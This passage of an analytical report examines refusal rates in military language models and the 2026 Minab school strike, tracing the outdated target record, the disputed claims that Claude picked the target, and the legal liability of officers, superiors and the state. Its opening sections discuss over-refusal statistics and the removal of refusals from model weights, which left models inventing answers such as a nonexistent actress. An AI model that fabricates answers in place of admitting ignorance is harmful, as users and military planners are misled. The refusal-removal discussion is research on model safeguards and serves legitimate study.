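The 10 unlawful requests in the example are a guess, and quite possibly too many. If only one request in 1,000 were unlawful, fewer than 5 percent of refusals would be right even in the better case. Some people would also disguise unlawful requests. If the model caught only half of the 10 but still refused just 2 percent of the lawful requests, 20 percent of its refusals would be right. The figure is 2.3 percent for a model that catches nearly every unlawful request but refuses two-fifths of the lawful ones.

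Supporters of lawful refusal therefore have as much reason as EdgeRunner to get rid of false refusals, and they disagree with it only about correct ones.

### Do fewer refusals mean fewer admissions of ignorance?

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can remove most of its refusals after training. Doing so may also weaken the abstentions a military buyer would want to keep, since in both cases the model declines to answer.

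*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers weakened the safety refusals of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found that it became less likely to abstain when asked about things that don't exist. In one example, they asked who played a made-up character in *When We First Met*, a real film. The unaltered model expressed uncertainty and didn't identify anyone by that name. The altered model named an actress who doesn't exist either.

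Itai and colleagues found that internal patterns for safety refusals and for missing knowledge overlapped only modestly. They studied just two models, both tiny by current standards, and the patterns may overlap less in larger ones.

EdgeRunner's figures suggest a similar danger in a military model. Another of its tests has 1,047 questions written by a language model, many of which are unanswerable or contain invented terms. EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter model originally refused 95 percent of these questions and almost never replied that it lacked the information. After the company removed many of the model's refusals, the model answered 76 percent of the questions and never said that it lacked the information.

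Once its refusals were removed, the model answered instead, even though many of the questions had no answer. Some of those replies may have been harmless. For example, "Which carrier do you mean?" would have counted as an answer because it contains no typical refusal phrase. But a model that never indicates it lacks information on a test like this is probably making things up. The original model barely abstained either, so removing its refusals exposed a weakness that was already there.

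The altered model's scores on other military tasks also fell, but by an average of only 2 percent, while its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, fell by 13 percent. When EdgeRunner raised the answer rate on the veterans' questions from about 70 to 93 percent, the average loss on military tasks grew to 14 percent. FitzGerald and colleagues consider losses of that size unacceptable and recommend training a military model without the unwanted refusals in the first place.

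That might work better, but such a model wouldn't necessarily learn to abstain. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), making a model larger or giving it standard training doesn't reliably enable it to recognise questions it can't answer, but training designed for the purpose helps. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites research in which further training on other material made models worse at abstaining. An army could accidentally cause the same problem when it adapts a model to its own jargon and documents.

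A model can refuse few requests and still say when it doesn't know the answer. In the same test with unanswerable questions, Llama 4 Scout refused much less often than most models, yet it replied that it lacked the information 12 percent of the time, one of the highest rates. A developer can train a model both to answer soldiers' questions about explosives and to say when it has no information about a particular missile, but the buyer has to request both behaviors and test them separately. A contract that required only "minimal refusal rates" could reward a model for inventing an answer, because that would count as one fewer refusal.

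## The Minab school strike: was the model to blame?

The error behind the Minab strike was in an American intelligence database years before any language model could have read it. Iran had turned a building on a naval base into a primary school, but the database still listed it as military. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the school while parents were arriving to take their children home. Within days, people online were saying Claude had picked the target.

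The Pentagon's inquiry was still secret in late September. Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of it may be wrong. But several news organisations have reported the main points, and their accounts are fairly consistent.

### The morning of 28 February

The Associated Press reconstructed the morning's events from videos, satellite images and interviews. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a base of Iran's paramilitary Revolutionary Guard. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, the staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children.

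Accounts differ about when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said they hit at about 10:45. Airwars (2026), the casualty record of a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, quotes an injured teacher who put the first explosion at about 11:16. A father interviewed for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the attack began.

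At least two missiles, or three by some accounts, hit the school and the pharmacy beside it. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first missile hit, the principal moved a group of children into the prayer room for safety, and that the second then hit that part of the building.

The evidence points clearly to the United States, although President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike. ProPublica recounts that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and that Iranian state media showed Tomahawk fragments from the site. No other party to the war is known to have that missile. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had also found the United States responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026).

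The number of dead is less certain. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on early lists with details on body bags and caskets, but nobody from outside Iran could visit the site. Reports citing Iranian state media also give different figures. AP reports 168 people killed, while Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives 168 children and 14 adults.

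| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, cited by AP | 168 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| The Minab prosecutor in April, cited by Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, from names | At least 157 | 123 |

The two lowest counts are probably the most accurate. The prosecutor lowered Iran's figure from 168 after DNA tests, and the government had no obvious reason to want a smaller number. The explosions tore many of the bodies apart, so the early tallies may have counted some people twice. Airwars worked from dozens of sources and found names for at least 157 people, although one paragraph of its record still gives a minimum of 152, apparently from an earlier version.

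### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show that Iran fenced the school building off from the rest of the base between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times found that the nearby watchtowers were gone, that the school had three public entrances, and that someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

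The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. For the Minab building, that agency was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff at Central Command, according to someone who knows the process. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes the main database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

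The DIA's record labelled the school a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command. One of The Washington Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory. An Iranian news agency has said the wider complex included a furniture and appliance workshop. That might explain the word "factory", but nobody has reported a connection.

At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the mistake and recorded in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the people who developed targets never saw the note. Analysts later reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. Those reviews may have done harm, because a planner who sees that colleagues have checked a record repeatedly has more reason to trust it.

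Iran's navy wasn't a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early days, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

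### The warnings and the approval

CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Its sources said the commanders had received messages that the information behind the targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon had built these alerts into the software it uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency".

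Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of the CNN report for China's state news agency, reports that Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so the analysts first updated records on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats to American forces. Many lower-priority records were still out of date when the war began, and some relied on ten-year-old information. Both MIDB and MARS carried notices that users had to update information on Iranian targets before using it.

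These notices were about the age of the data. Nobody has reported that the notices identified the building as a school, or that a commander knew it was one and approved the strike anyway. A US official told AP that the people developing targets didn't know it was a school.

Several people should still have had a chance to find out. Military lawyers review proposed targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. An optional step called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It isn't publicly known whether Central Command vetted the school as a target, or who approved it.

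Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images and intelligence a targeting officer receives are "just the start", but that it was common to rely on outdated imagery. So the military often didn't follow its own rule, which would have saved the school.

Bryant's former office was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created in 2022 on instructions from Congress. One of its jobs was to update the "no-strike" lists of schools, hospitals and mosques. Hegseth cut the office heavily after he took over the Pentagon, and Bryant told AP that work on the lists stopped. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

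The cuts may well have removed the last good chance to catch the error, because planners use the no-strike lists as a second check on the target database. But the cuts didn't cause the error. By the time Hegseth made them, the wrong label had gone uncorrected under three presidents, and Bryant says the no-strike list was already known to be out of date when he worked there.

### The first claims about Claude

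The theory that Claude chose the school grew out of an accurate Wall Street Journal report, which Olson repeated on 4 March, that Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. Readers already knew of Claude because they had spent the previous week following the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. According to Memo Daily's *When The Machine Takes The Fall*, the theory then spread quickly online because it matched a common fear about AI in war. Nobody produced any evidence linking Claude to this particular school.

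Some people immediately objected to the focus on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (8 March 2026) argued that the debate was obscuring the fact that Americans were to blame.

But the claim soon appeared in places that looked authoritative. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, states that a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". According to a label on the page, an AI system wrote that summary. The machine-written explanation underneath contradicts it, stating that "no direct harm or incident has occurred" and classifying the event as only a hazard.

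The articles listed under the entry date from 18 and 19 March, and most are Italian coverage of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Only one, from the outlet TPI, seems to be the source for the fatal error the entry describes. The OECD warns against reporting the monitor's contents as its official view. Citing the entry as an OECD finding would therefore be wrong, but a reader who saw only the title and first sentence could easily do so.

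The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, an entry in a public catalogue with human editors, is worded more carefully. Its title includes both "purportedly" and "reportedly", and the entry lists Maven and Claude as "alleged implicated" systems. But an automatic classification further down the page gives "AI" as the main cause.

### Human error in the March reports

The New York Times published the first detailed account of the inquiry on 11 March. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other software were to blame, but officials thought this unlikely and described the strike as the result of a common human error in wartime. The newspaper also reported, without attributing it to the officials, that Claude "does not directly create targets", though it works with Maven to point out places of interest to intelligence officers.

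The article compares Minab to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had checked. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin". The same kind of mistake can happen without AI.

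A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos. The base would have been on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argued that AI probably wouldn't have made this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

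Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign. Much of what they said was about how the military normally picks targets, which is good evidence of what probably happened but doesn't confirm it. Military Times treated the Semafor report as confirming the view of Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had called the strike a targeting failure, but Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of it.

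The claim about Claude persisted after these reports. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*, a commentary on mistakes Claude made when discussing the strike, refers in passing to "the missiles it directs". No report of the inquiry has said that Claude directed missiles.

### Kevin Baker and the speed of targeting

In an essay that Longreads excerpts, Kevin Baker argues that the question about Claude was a distraction from the military's effort to shorten the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it. People chose to shorten it and designed systems like Maven to do so. If the public argues about a chatbot, it may overlook the surrounding system and the people who built and bought that system.

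Baker points out that the school was on Google Maps and that a search engine could have found it, but he writes that "nobody searched" and that at 1,000 decisions an hour "nobody was going to." The file on the target looked complete because it left out everything that didn't fit its categories.

The point about the file is a good one, because an officer who looked at the record would have seen a military facility with a number and coordinates, and no sign that anything was missing. The point about speed needs some correction. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or roughly 42 an hour. Each strike involves more than one decision, but 1,000 decisions an hour seems to describe the system's capacity rather than any person's workload in the Minab strike. This target had also been on file for years, and the government had spent weeks planning the war, so somebody had time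 to search.

CNN's later report supports a modified version of Baker's argument. The demand for targets affected the weeks of preparation as well as the first day, and analysts spent their limited time on the targets that seemed most dangerous. As a result, the long list that leaders wanted quickly included old records. The Pentagon could have made the same choice with paper files, but software that can handle thousands of targets makes a long list more tempting.

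### Amodei's remark about the final decision

On 10 June, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reported on Dario Amodei's interview with Bloomberg. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. He added that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here".

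The Next Web objects that these statements conflict, because someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether a human decided. This objection is a little too strict. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had said in March that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot, and nobody has reported that a machine launched the missiles by itself. Amodei had reason to believe that a person approved the strike, though he was relying on the Pentagon's word.

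The larger problem is that Amodei's principle would be satisfied whether a person approved the school as a target after an hour with fresh images or after a glance at a list. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) accuses him of being "quick to shift blame" to an unnamed human.

His remark resembles Elish's description of moral crumple zones, where the person who formally decides takes the blame for a whole system. But the operators she describes mostly lacked good information, whereas the commanders in CNN's account had warnings and set them aside. If CNN's account is right, blaming the commanders isn't unfair. It may still be unfair to blame an officer further down the chain of command who trusted the record and was never told about the warnings.

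### From the missed note to "overreliance on AI"

The Los Angeles Times reported on the analyst's note at the end of June, and CNN reported on the warnings just over a week later. In March, "human error" had suggested a tired analyst who overlooked a fence. The two reports broadened its meaning to include databases the Pentagon had reportedly never connected and senior commanders who were reportedly in a hurry.

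Coverage of the strike turned back to AI in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) summarised it on 19 September. The officials described a combination of failures, which *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Another summary adds staff cuts.

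That other summary is Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The headline is misleading because the Pentagon had said nothing officially, AI was one of several causes, and the officials were criticising people for relying too heavily on it. Erfan's own text makes most of this clear, but headlines reach more people than the text below them.

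The September account seems to contradict officials' view in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, but both could be true. A naval building had become a school, and the software didn't write the wrong label. Still, staff who trusted a polished system may have checked less than they would have with a paper file, which is the automation bias that Woodcock and Dorsey worry about.

The September officials could draw on completed interviews, so their account deserves more weight than the preliminary one. But spreading the blame across software, old databases and overworked staff also suits a military institution, because then no particular general is at fault. Without access to the inquiry, outsiders can't tell how much of the failure the investigators attribute to AI, or which checks they think people skipped because of it.

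### The unpublished inquiry

After the preliminary assessment, the military opened a formal investigation that would include interviews with everyone from planners to the people who carried out the strike, as Michigan Public (2026) reported on 12 March. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May Cooper said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Central Command still had the report in July.

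Congress has tried to get the report released. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he released the findings. On 13 July, 25 Democratic senators demanded the full report and a public version within a week in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). One of them, Senator Tim Kaine, asked in a separate letter which officials still had to approve the report and why the analyst's concern had been ignored (Kaine, 2026). He wanted answers by 14 August.

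The Pentagon hadn't released the investigation by 24 September, when Chennamkulath's article appeared. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month.

CNN also found that Central Command hadn't ordered a standard intelligence review of the Minab strike. American analysts assess the damage from important strikes in three stages. They finished the first two within a week, but as of early July nobody had asked for the third, in which the DIA usually examines all the imagery and other intelligence. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025 a third-stage review had undermined Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the DIA's director lost his job.

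A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be independent of agencies, such as the DIA, that might share the blame. It makes sense not to let the DIA judge its own database, but another source said both reviews could have happened at once. The delay did practical as well as political harm. Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while American forces were still bombing Iran, so commanders who might have avoided a similar mistake couldn't learn from them.

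Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He accepted that old intelligence might have been the cause, then suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be AI-generated.

### What is known about Maven and Claude

US forces used Maven in the campaign. The Washington Post reports that during planning Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance. Maven also helps planners match forces to targets. It may therefore have displayed the school, ranked it or helped assign a missile to it.

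The evidence suggests that Maven didn't put the school on the target list. The building had a military record long before the war. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post it would be surprising if the site hadn't already been on a target list, and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. The New York Times' sources say officers at Central Command created the coordinates from DIA data. If Maven did suggest the school, it was most likely repeating what was already in the database.

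There is less evidence about Claude. It was in Maven on 28 February, where it scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder repeats a claim that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces also struck roughly 1,000 targets that day, so somebody may have reported the number struck as the number suggested, much as commentators did with the 2,000 targets attributed to Grok.

Nobody has published evidence showing whether Claude read, summarised or ranked the record for this building. A staff officer could have asked it for a summary of naval sites in southern Iran and got a paragraph that included the school. The Pentagon could presumably find out from its own records, but Anthropic couldn't, because it has no access to what people ask Claude on classified networks.

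Even if Claude summarised the record, that wouldn't mean it caused the strike, because a human assistant with the same database would also have written that the building was military. Claude would deserve more of the blame if it had seen the analyst's note or the age warnings and left them out, or if it had invented a reason to rank the site higher, but there is no sign that it did either.

No evidence supports the claim that Claude chose the school. A good deal of evidence, though most of it from unnamed officials, suggests that people kept a false record, missed a correct note and approved the strike without a proper check. The claim that reliance on AI made these people less careful is plausible and comes from people close to the inquiry, but it is much harder to verify.

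### Would more refusals have saved the school?

Suppose the military had used a model that refused far more often than Claude. A planner asking about the Minab site would have described it as a naval facility, because the record listed it as one, and would not have mentioned children. The request would have looked the same as hundreds of lawful ones, so the model would have had no more reason to refuse it than a soldier would.

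A model that was wary of all military requests could refuse anyway. GPT-5.2 refused 95 percent of the questions in EdgeRunner's veterans' test, and it might have declined to rank any list of targets. But then it would have declined to rank the missile launchers too, and nobody would have learned anything about the school from the refusal. A model that refused only 2 percent of such requests, more or less at random, would have had a 98 percent chance of answering the request that included the school.

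Planners could also have worked around a refusal, since the rest of Maven probably didn't depend on Claude. Commanders willing to bypass warnings in their own databases would hardly have stopped because Claude refused to help.

If the planners needed another week for analysts to update the records, their commanders could have given it to them. Constant refusals might also have provided that time by slowing the whole campaign, but an unreliable tool is a poor way to get it.

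Minab is therefore poor evidence against minimal-refusal models, because a model that refused every unlawful request it could recognise would have treated this target the same way as one that refused nothing. It is equally poor evidence that refusals hinder the military, since no report mentions a refusal at any stage.

### Would a warning about old data have saved it?

The military's databases and targeting software already warned users that the records on Iranian targets needed updating, but senior commanders went ahead. If Claude had noted in a summary that the information was old, it would have repeated a warning that people were already ignoring.

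The existing warnings, though, seem to have applied to Iranian targets in general, so a commander couldn't use them to identify which records were dangerously wrong. The commander had to either delay many targets or ignore all the warnings. False refusals have a similar effect, because people learn to disregard an alert they see everywhere.

A better warning could leave analysts with fewer targets to check, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carried an age warning and an analyst needed 20 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 133 hours. If a program instead compared the 1,000 targets with public maps and found 10 that seemed to be schools or clinics, one analyst could check those in three hours and 20 minutes.

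Even the 133 hours of checks isn't much for a war the government spent weeks planning, since 20 analysts could finish them in a day. The real checks may have taken far longer, and the analysts had other urgent work. But it's hard to believe the military had no time to check fixed sites close to civilians.

A warning that an analyst identified the building as a school in 2019, or that newer images showed a playground and a separate entrance, would probably have prevented the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. The reporting suggests that commanders were willing to trust old records, but gives no sign that they were willing to bomb a school. A commander who overrode such a specific warning also couldn't have claimed afterwards not to have known.

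A language model could produce such a warning only if it had access to the right information. The 2019 note was in a tool that wasn't connected to the target database, and at least one other intelligence database had the same problem. A model given only the official record would have found a military code and an old date. Maven also runs on classified networks, where a model presumably can't search the web as Albergotti imagines. The Pentagon would first have to connect its own systems or copy public map data onto the classified networks.

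An ordinary program can do much of this without a language model. It can compare coordinates with a map, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services like Google Maps could flag oddities for a person to review. A language model would be more useful for reading the free-text remarks that analysts leave in various systems, which might mention a school that no database field records.

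If a record had no date, the model would also have to tell the officer so instead of writing a confident summary.

Such checks would produce false alarms, because maps contain mistakes and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. That is a reason to have a person review each flagged target instead of removing it automatically. The reviewer would need current images, enough time and the authority to take a target off the list.

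## Who is liable in law, in war and in civilian life

Nobody can sue or court-martial a language model. If one contributes to a death in war, liability may fall on the officers who prepared and approved the strike, their superiors, the state, and the companies that supplied the software. A different legal test applies to each, so the United States could owe reparations for the Minab strike even if none of its officers committed a crime.

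Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that some breaches of the law of war aren't war crimes, so lawyers ask whether a strike broke the law separately from who should answer for it. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the evidence of a violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* and took up American accountability the next day in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

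### Whether the strike broke the law of war

The missile that hit the school seems to have landed where it was aimed. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact.

The rule of distinction requires a target to be a military objective. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, says that an attack on a building that was in fact civilian breaks this rule on its face. The United States, however, considers such an attack lawful if the attackers believed reasonably and in good faith that the target was military. On the American view, the dispute is therefore over whether the officers' belief was reasonable, because sincerity alone isn't enough.

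The Pentagon has a harder time satisfying the duty of precaution, which requires planners to verify targets as far as feasible. The school was a fixed building, its conversion was visible in commercial satellite images, and the government had weeks to plan. Just Security finds the use of years-old data on such a site hard to reconcile with this duty, and treats the failure to verify as a separate violation.

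The rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, adds little here. An officer who thought the building was an unoccupied naval facility would have expected almost no civilian harm, so the strike could have seemed proportionate to him, but that judgment would be only as reliable as the check of what the building was.

More than 100 international law experts said on 2 April that the strike "likely violates international humanitarian law". Dannenbaum and Rona co-wrote the statement, according to Just Security's *U.S.-Israel-Iran War* collection.

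*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a commentary on a Duke University site, objected that critics were alleging war crimes without key facts. It cited Admiral Cooper's remark that the school stood on an "active" cruise missile base. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law can't give the public the quick legal clarity it wants after civilians die.

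That caution is sensible about individuals, because their guilt depends on what they knew, but it is less persuasive about precautions. An active base next door doesn't make a school a military objective, and much is already public about how long the record had been wrong. The Pentagon could still have a defence if its secret files show that officers made serious checks, but the reporting so far suggests they did not.

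### Officers who prepared and approved the strike

Whether an officer committed a crime depends mainly on his state of mind. The table covers the possible states of mind of someone who approves a school as a target.

| State of mind | What the officer knew | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | He knew it was a school and wanted to hit it | War crime |
| Recklessness | He knew there was a serious risk that it was civilian and took that risk without good reason | War crime on a wider reading of the law, but not on the usual American one |
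| Negligence | He didn't see the risk, but a careful officer would have | Possibly dereliction of duty |
| Reasonable mistake | He checked properly and was still wrong | Probably no offence |

The lawyers disagree most about recklessness. Just Security relies on the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. On that reading, a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of a war crime.

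Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, takes the wider view that "willfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, cites the International Committee of the Red Cross and a 2003 ruling to that effect by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town without wanting to kill civilians, but takes a high and unjustifiable risk of doing so. Kumar acknowledges that experts disagree, and that American military lawyers generally take "willfully" to mean deliberately.

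The choice between these readings could decide the outcome at Minab, because there is no good evidence that anyone meant to hit a school. Marta Bo, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She found the failures so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the officers either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. It is plausible that they accepted the risk, but the claim of intent seems too strong, since officers who think a school is a naval building don't intend to attack children, however careless they are.

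All three analyses predate CNN's July report that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If the report is right, recklessness is much easier to argue, because a commander who has been told that the records need checking knows he is taking a risk. A prosecutor would still have to show that he understood the risk to civilians was serious, and the warnings apparently concerned the age of the data in general. The prosecutor also couldn't simply combine what different people knew. The analyst who identified the school in 2019 didn't approve the strike, and there is no evidence that the commander who approved it had seen the analyst's note.

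Just Security calls on investigators to find out whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit and before the later ones did. Officers who knew that children were sheltering inside and could still have stopped the next missile would be in far worse legal trouble than officers who had launched all the missiles together.

### The UN mission's finding

The UN mission adopted the wider reading. In a report on 17 September, it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) explains that the mission based this finding on a reckless failure to verify the target.

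The mission's standard of proof is much lower than a criminal court's, and its findings are not binding. It also had neither American answers to its questions nor the Pentagon's full findings. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Both attacked the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

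The better objections are to the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects it, though its author has "no doubt" that the United States committed war crimes in this conflict. Rona also thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

The word "indiscriminate" is one difficulty. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, as when someone fires rockets roughly towards a city. The mission itself found that the Americans aimed at this building. The mission's defenders could answer that an attacker who hasn't checked what a building is can't claim to have directed a missile at a military objective. That argument is reasonable, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the term, and a court might well prefer to call the strike a negligent attack on the wrong building.

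### Dereliction of duty

Dereliction of duty is an easier charge for American military prosecutors to prove. It is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members. A prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through negligence, but does not have to prove that the accused meant to hit a school.

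According to Just Security, this is the most realistic route to individual accountability for Minab. An officer whose job was to update the record, or to check it before approving the target, could face a court-martial if he didn't do it. An officer who asked for time to check and was refused would have a good defence.

Article 92 covers only people in uniform. If a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for the record, a court-martial couldn't try the analyst for dereliction. Dereliction also seems a poor description of what happened. American military law doesn't make war crimes a separate category of offence, so prosecutors have to charge dereliction or ordinary offences such as murder and manslaughter. Kumar cites a retired military lawyer who thinks murder and manslaughter fit targeting decisions badly.

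Past practice suggests that any punishment would be light. In 2015 American forces repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Military investigators found that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They declined to call the attack a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Kumar describes the discipline the military imposed as minimal.

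An officer could argue in his defence that software had ranked the target highly. This would help only if he had good grounds to trust the ranking and no warning about the data. Bo adds that planners can choose which data these systems use and have them flag old records, so failing to set the systems up properly could itself breach the duty of precaution. The people who configured the system could therefore be liable even if the defence protects the officer.

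### Superiors who didn't choose the target

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known that they were committing the crimes, or were about to, and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A civilian superior, such as Hegseth, is liable only if he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security applies the civilian standard to commanders too, which understates their risk of liability.

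But even the test for commanders requires a crime by someone below them. If the officers who prepared the Minab target were merely negligent, they committed no war crime, so a general who should have supervised them better is not liable for one either. He could still face a dereliction charge for his own failure. A general who personally approved the strike after reading the warnings would be judged on his own recklessness.

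Kumar would extend the inquiry to Hegseth, who dismantled much of the system for preventing civilian harm and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The cuts reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one full-time employee, according to ProPublica, as quoted by Common Dreams. Congress could fairly ask whether that was reckless. A criminal case looks weak, because a prosecutor would have to connect a staffing decision to a particular crime that Hegseth had clear information about.

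It is also unclear who would bring such a case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but that would expose its own officials to investigation. The UN Security Council could refer the war to the court, but the United States could veto the referral. American prosecutors could use the federal War Crimes Act. Just Security notes that the act lets the secretaries of defense and state give the Justice Department their views on a prosecution. Hegseth could therefore comment on a case about his own department.

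### The state

A state can be liable even if no officer is guilty. Under the rule that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of its armed forces are attributable to it, including what they do with software they bought. So if American planners failed to take feasible precautions, the United States is responsible, whether the failure began with an analyst, a commander or a model.

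A responsible state must make full reparation, which can include compensation and rehabilitation for the injured. It must also investigate possible war crimes by its forces and prosecute where appropriate. The Pentagon has opened an administrative inquiry under an Army regulation. Kumar argues that the inquiry won't meet those obligations by itself, because such inquiries find facts and make recommendations, and past ones didn't consider war crimes.

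The families would struggle to enforce any of this. The United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and in 2018 it gave notice to end the treaty with Iran that had allowed some cases there. In American courts, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime.

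Iran has won money from the United States over a mistaken attack before. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the two governments settled, and the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. The families had waited almost eight years and needed a government willing to take up their case.

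### The contractor

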